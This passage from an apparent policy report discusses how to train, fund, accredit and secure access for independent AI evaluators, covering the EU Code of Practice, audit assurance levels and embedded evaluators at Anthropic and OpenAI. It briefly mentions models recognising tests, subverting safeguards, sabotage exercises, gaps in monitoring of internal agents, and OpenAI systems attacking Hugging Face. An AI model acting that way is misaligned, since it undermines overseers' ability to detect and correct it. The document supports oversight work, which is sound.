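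If the forecast is right, Ide's estimates for 2055 and 2100 are irrelevant, because they assume that human experts will still be doing much the same work decades from now. The example of the 300 experts also becomes much less relevant, because nothing in it changes for the first four years. A safety organisation that believed the forecast might reasonably tell its senior staff to stop mentoring and spend all their time on the next two years' models.

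However, the definition compares AI working without people to people working without AI, so a company could pass that point and still do better with both. Evaluators would also be needed to check whether the AI researchers were good enough to work alone. But this is a reason to have experts in 2027, and a junior hired now won't be one by then.

The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development much, which is now less certain. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) lists reports from late November that Anthropic had delayed training its next model over concerns about safety and self-improvement, and that OpenAI had called for a slower pace without giving details. It is too early to know whether this will slow development substantially. If it does, the field will have more time to train people, and probably more work for them.

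Training can be worthwhile even if AI will probably make it unnecessary. In the invented example, an expert stays for 6.7 years on average (1/0.15), and three-quarters of juniors become experts, so each junior hired yields about five years of expert work. Suppose training a junior takes one year of an expert's time in total. If a year of expert work is worth the same whenever it happens, training is worthwhile as long as the chance that human experts will still be needed is above 20%.

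Expert work may be worth much more now, though, while developers are making decisions about the systems that could replace researchers. If a year of an expert's time today is worth three years in the 2030s, training juniors is worthwhile only if the chance that human experts will still be needed then is above 60%. Lifland and colleagues would probably put it below that, and someone who expects slower progress would put it above. So whether to keep training juniors depends on how urgent the present work is as well as on when AI will overtake the experts.

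An organisation that can't settle the question could shorten the training. A junior might learn in a few months to check a judge model's flags against transcripts with known answers, and one who could do this reliably would save senior staff time in 2027. If AI then progressed more slowly than forecast, that junior would already be partway to becoming an expert.

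## What oversight institutions need from independent evaluators

Even if an AI system could audit a model as well as an expert, a regulator would need more from an independent evaluator. The regulator also has to know whether the evaluator saw the relevant evidence, whether the evaluator had a reason to please the developer, and who will be accountable if the finding is wrong. AI can make a newcomer more competent, but it does much less to meet these other needs, which depend on contracts, money and reputation.

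The first requirement for evaluators in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) is expertise, including an understanding of how evaluations go wrong. The second is independence, which means evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

Evaluators' access to developers matters as much as their skill. Until recently, developers often let outsiders test only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that this is too little because some of the most serious risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before the public can. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. The finished model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research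 argues that final testing could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A newcomer with excellent tools but no inside access would also have missed it.

Someone also has to be accountable for the finding. A regulator can question an auditor, publicise its mistakes or reject its future work, but these measures have little effect on an AI model. If an AI system did the analysis, a person or organisation would still have to take responsibility for the conclusion and know enough to defend it.

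### Europe's rule on outside evaluators

The European Union included several of these requirements in a Code of Practice published in July 2025. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission says the code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

Developers who sign agree to test these models themselves and to have independent external evaluators test them too. The risks they must consider include help with biological and other weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation.

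To qualify, an external evaluator needs significant expertise in the risk it is testing for and skill and experience in testing models. It must have suitable procedures for keeping information secure, and must agree to protect the developer's commercial secrets if it needs to see them. The Code gives examples of what counts as expertise for members of an evaluation team. One is a PhD, recognised publications or equivalent research or engineering experience. Another is having developed a published evaluation method that other researchers have reviewed or widely use. A third is three years' work in a directly relevant field or, if the field is new, equivalent experience from studying it or from work that transfers to it.

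A chemist or doctor could contribute to a qualified team, because the Code asks the team to combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. A recent graduate who runs Petri well would have more trouble. AI can help the graduate do the work but can't replace three years of experience, which someone starting in January 2027 won't have until 2030.

The developer must give evaluators enough access, information, time and computing power. Depending on the test, access can include the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and a version with as few safeguards as possible. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. Evaluators also need engineering support to find bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is. The developer may not undermine their tests by storing or analysing their inputs and the model's replies unless the evaluators agree.

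There are two exemptions. A developer doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already passed a full assessment or was on the market before the rules. Among other conditions, the new model must score at most negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, and the developer must know of no other reason to think it riskier.

The second exemption applies when the developer can't appoint qualified evaluators. The developer must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 working days, and must promptly notify any evaluators it identifies. It can then go ahead without qualified evaluators, but must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

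A shortage of evaluators reduces outside scrutiny. The developer is also the first to judge how much the missing evaluation matters, which is the kind of judgment an outsider would otherwise check.

The exemption is still defensible. Without it, a developer that couldn't find a qualified evaluator might have to hold back a model or hire someone unqualified. The European think tank interface recommended in its *Position Statement* that outside assessments be required by default, with an exemption allowed only after a four-week search. It argued that this would account for how new the field is and give new evaluation organisations enough certainty to enter the market.

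The definition of "qualified" therefore matters a lot. If it included anyone who could run an auditing agent and copy its scores into a report, developers could always find an evaluator, but the evaluation might be worth little. If it excluded capable people who had learned the work in unusual ways, developers could use the exemption more often. AI makes it harder to decide who should qualify because it makes good and bad evaluators' reports look more alike.

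### Four levels of assurance

A regulator can learn very little from an evaluation, even one by qualified outsiders, if the evaluators had to take the company's word for most of the facts. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make clear how much confidence an audit justifies. They want auditors to examine the whole company, including its models, its computer security and how it makes safety decisions.

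| Level | What auditors can assess | Proposed use or status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, with heavy reliance on information from the company | Starting point for all developers of the most capable AI; the best existing practice in January 2026 |
| AAL-2 | More of the risks across the company, with more confidential information and less reliance on its statements | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
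| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The same range, with enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

To raise an audit from AAL-1 to AAL-2, the auditors have to see information the company would normally keep private and compare it with what the company says in public. Running more tests on the model isn't enough by itself. Some of this work suits people who can't program. A former bank auditor or a policy graduate might be good at reading governance records and interviewing staff, though they would need a technical colleague to explain what a training record implies.

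AI can help at the higher levels too. Brundage and colleagues note that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its systems, so they recommend continuous automated monitoring between deeper assessments. They also suggest having AI summarise or analyse information too sensitive for the auditors to see. This could widen access, but the auditors would have to trust the summary, and in Anthropic's saboteur exercise the auditing agent's summary missed two of the three saboteurs.

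Some of the proposal's 48 co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. These organisations know the practical difficulties well, but they would also get more work if companies adopted the proposal.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Since the proposal appeared, the two companies have begun to let evaluators work on their premises. In October 2026, Anthropic started giving a team from METR what it calls employee-like access. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. But Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive information, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

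*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents METR's first results under close access. It contains METR's overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, so readers know roughly what is missing. They still can't check the reasoning themselves and have to decide how far to trust METR.

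METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts the company's conclusion that the catastrophic risks from its models in mid-July were low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

This is some evidence against *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), which argued in September that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to check Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that the rules for financial auditors would treat some such ties as conflicts of interest. METR's ties evidently didn't stop it from disagreeing with Anthropic on an important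 question, though nobody can tell whether they softened anything else it said.

Gyges's argument about authority is stronger. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Those supervisors have legal authority, whereas Anthropic invited METR in and, as Gyges argues, can withdraw the invitation.

OpenAI has a different arrangement. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November 2026.

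| Assessor | What it will assess | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert safeguards, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Chooses its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect problems such as deception | Six weeks from early December; no payment from OpenAI |
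| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) gives some indication of what evaluators can achieve with deep access. In three weeks of testing, two researchers, one from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found gaps in how OpenAI monitored its internal AI agents.

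The new assessors will work under tighter limits than OpenAI had led people to expect. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access isn't comparable. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and any requests for more access. Transluce isn't allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although Apollo Research argues that such models may pose some of the most severe risks.

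In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, notes that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal messages. Von Arx says interviews matter because employees tell evaluators what they are missing. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people it hasn't approved in advance, that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

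OpenAI can ask assessors to remove confidential information. Under Apollo Research's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), this can include the evidence behind a conclusion, but OpenAI can't request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

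OpenAI can also request delays. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that the company wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Security researchers commonly agree to this because publishing an unfixed flaw would help attackers. A delay is harder to justify when assessors find that a company has underestimated a risk, since outsiders may want to act on that finding immediately.

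The right to describe these limits is one of the most useful terms in the agreements. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats it as essential. Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It will also give the complete report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. An evaluator needs experience to use these rights well. A newcomer who receives only 20 selected transcripts may not know that there are more, or that leaving them out undermines the finding.

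Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, since nobody was forcing OpenAI to create it, but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise. Both judgments seem right, because the assessors will see much more than outsiders usually do, but OpenAI will still control most of what they see.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators who rely on employees for information need those employees to feel free to talk. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

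The researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public statements don't settle who is right. A company can have good reasons to punish careless handling of secrets, and it can also use confidentiality rules to get rid of critics. Either way, an employee who has read about the dismissals may hesitate to tell an outside evaluator something awkward.

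Rules about who may talk to evaluators could make employees more or less willing to speak. OpenAI's approval system gives some employees explicit permission to speak, which may reassure them. But if other employees approach Apollo Research, Apollo must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. An employee worried about retaliation might therefore decide not to approach Apollo.

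### More tests but fewer separate judgments

If experts become scarce, institutions will probably use AI to get more work out of those who remain. One expert supervising many auditing agents could run more tests in a month than a large team used to run in a year. An institution might then believe that a model had passed many independent tests, even though one person designed the tests and one judge model scored them.

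Experts' mistakes tend to be noticed when someone else looks at the same evidence and disagrees. The researchers in TASTE often disagreed, so a single expert's verdict may depend heavily on which expert the institution asked. Few organisations seem to be available, and METR is both embedded at Anthropic and one of OpenAI's four assessors. If METR's methods had a blind spot, the public could get the same mistaken impression of both companies.

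Additional evaluators are more useful when they judge independently. Suppose three evaluators examine a model with a serious flaw, and each has a 30% chance of missing it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. If all three rely entirely on the same tool, they all catch the flaw or all miss it, so the chance stays at 30%.

Now suppose that they rely on the shared tool for half of all flaws and judge the other half separately. The chance that all three miss a flaw is

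0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 2.7% ≈ 16%.

More generally, if *m* is each evaluator's chance of missing a flaw, *n* is the number of evaluators and *s* is the share of flaws for which they depend on the same tool, then

chance that all miss it = *s* × *m* + (1 − *s*) × *m*ⁿ.

| Share of flaws left to the shared tool | All three evaluators miss | All ten evaluators miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | Less than 0.001% |
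| One-fifth | 8.2% | 6.0% |
| Half | 16.4% | 15.0% |
| All | 30% | 30% |

When evaluators share a tool for half of the flaws, adding seven more who use the same tool lowers the chance of missing a flaw only from 16.4% to 15.0%. Adding instead one evaluator who is no better than the others but works entirely separately lowers it to 4.9%. An institution seeking a second opinion should therefore care more about how the evaluator reached it than about how many people signed the report.

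A shared tool can still be worth having if it is good enough, because the danger of sharing it depends on its quality as well as on how many people use it. Suppose a tool cuts each evaluator's chance of missing a flaw from 30% to 15%, but the evaluators leave half of the flaws to the tool. All three evaluators would then miss a flaw 7.7% of the time, compared with 2.7% when they worked separately without it. If the tool cut each evaluator's misses to about 5%, the group would do as well as before, probably at much lower cost.

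Separate judgments also produce more false alarms. If three independent evaluators each wrongly report a flaw in 10% of sound models, at least one of the three will report a flaw in 27% of those models. An expert usually then has to work out which evaluator is right.

### Depending on the company under review

A shortage can also make evaluators more dependent on the companies they evaluate. They may need those companies' tools and models because nobody else has anything as good. AISI's sabotage tests of Anthropic's models started from Petri, which Anthropic built. Anyone can inspect Petri's code, but an evaluator who used it unchanged would inherit Anthropic's assumptions about how models misbehave.

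The model inside an auditing agent is harder to inspect. If an agent running on Claude audits another version of Claude, the two may share blind spots. The model's developer can also withdraw it, change it or train it to refuse certain requests, without meaning to interfere with an audit. An institution that had let its own testing skills lapse would then struggle to continue its audits.

Working on-site also makes an evaluator depend on the company in practical ways. Transluce isn't taking money from OpenAI, but OpenAI will pay for the computing and supply the devices, infrastructure and workspace. Transluce can still use some of its own tools and tests on the available models, which gives it at least a partial check that doesn't rely on OpenAI's methods.

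Former employees present a similar problem. They are among the best people to audit a company because they know how training works and where the company might have cut corners, but they may also have friends there, hold shares or hope to go back. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period for people moving in either direction between developers and auditors, and OpenAI's protocols include such periods and disclosure of conflicts. Waiting periods are sensible, but they exclude some of the most qualified people when institutions are already struggling to find qualified auditors. Training newcomers who have never worked for a developer would ease this shortage, which makes it worthwhile even if former employees would do better audits at first.

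Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding evaluators and that there are no standards for their access. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation. An evaluation organisation that came to rely on that money would struggle to meet Anthropic's own requirement that evaluators not depend financially on the company.

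### What outsiders with cheap tools can add

AI might instead increase the number of separate judgments. A few years ago, checking a developer's claim about a model's behaviour took a team of engineers. Now a university group, journalist or doctor can download free software, write their own scenarios and test a released model in a few days. peralice's test of Claude Fable 5.2, for example, took a couple of days. Even if most such findings are wrong or trivial, a correct one may point experts to a problem they hadn't thought of.

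Outsiders are useful partly because they don't share the experts' habits. A children's nurse would probably write different scenarios from someone who has spent five years studying sabotage. Such an outsider is like the separate fourth evaluator in the invented example, who adds more than seven others who work alike.

Evaluators can also use models from different companies to check one another. If this meant that three evaluators had the same blind spot for a fifth of flaws instead of half, the chance that all three miss a flaw would fall from 16.4% to 8.2%. The real improvement may be smaller, because companies train their models on much of the same text and with similar methods. An evaluator could estimate the improvement by planting known flaws and counting how often different models miss the same ones.

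Open tools are less helpful when the evidence is secret. Outsiders can test a released model but can't examine a training run, an internal model or the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety claims is premature. Companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. On this view, standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on judgments whose basis they can't see.

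Brundage and colleagues reply in effect that transparency alone isn't enough, because some details are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them. These positions are partly compatible. A company could publish its test methods and results, which would let many more people look for mistakes, and share evidence that would help attackers or competitors only with evaluators who have inside access. The harder cases are findings that depend on a fact too dangerous to publish, where the public will still need a small group of people it has reason to trust.

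### Accreditation

Accreditation could make trust in evaluators depend less on personal connections. METR's long record with developers gives it credibility that a new organisation can't quickly acquire. A recognised certificate would give a capable newcomer evidence of competence besides a colleague's recommendation.

Brundage and colleagues propose several tiers of certification with endorsements for specialities, so a doctor could qualify to evaluate medical advice without qualifying to audit a training run. They also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees company auditors in the United States. The nonprofit would set standards, subject to government approval, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The think tank interface recommends that the EU's AI Office actively oversee evaluators and set up an accreditation scheme covering their competence,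 independence and integrity.

A useful examination would test more than whether candidates can operate the tools. It could include planted problems and faulty tools, like the proposed trial of novices and experts. Candidates should be able to use AI, since they will use it at work, but they should then have to explain their decisions in person, which would be hard for someone who had only copied the AI's conclusions.

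Cotra's argument suggests a limit to what such an examination could certify. Examiners can plant a known flaw and see who finds it, but they can't do this for dangers that nobody knows how to measure. If they tested only the parts of the work with clear answers, candidates would prepare for those, and institutions would trust the certificate too much on the rest. Brundage and colleagues themselves worry that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise.

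Accreditation can also raise the barrier it is supposed to lower. Fees, long experience requirements and approved methods would favour established organisations. If every candidate learned the same methods on the same tools, the scheme might produce more evaluators but make their mistakes more alike. The accrediting body could reduce that risk by requiring at least two organisations with different tools to examine the most capable models, though that would need more evaluators than the field seems to have.

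### Paying for training

The supply of evaluators won't grow much unless someone trains them. Employers have a weak incentive to do this, as Ide describes, and most of the remedies MATS's interviewees suggested would do more to help employers select people than train them.

Companies have announced investments large enough to make a difference. Anthropic and Accenture together plan to invest at least $400 million a year. If a senior evaluator costs $500,000 a year (an invented figure), 5% of that investment, or $20 million, would pay for 200 of them to teach one day a week. That may well be more than the field could spare, so experts' time and willingness would limit teaching more than money would. An independent fund should hold the money, because newcomers might hesitate to criticise a developer that had paid directly for their training.

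Beginners could learn from joining the embedded teams, but placing them there would be difficult. OpenAI has to approve Transluce's people, Apollo Research has only six places, and both organisations will want to use their best staff. Beginners could instead repeat parts of an audit on models the developer has already released, supervised by someone who worked on the original audit. They would learn which anomalies matter, and their work would check the original result. A certification scheme could count this work towards its experience requirement.

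Training and accreditation would still leave developers free to decide which evaluators to let in. To strengthen incentives, Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits of the advanced AI systems they buy, with the strictest requirements in fields such as health and defence, and to settle whether insurers may exclude AI risks from their policies. A company that needed an audit to win a government contract would have more reason to give accredited outsiders access, and evaluation organisations could hire juniors knowing there would be work for them.
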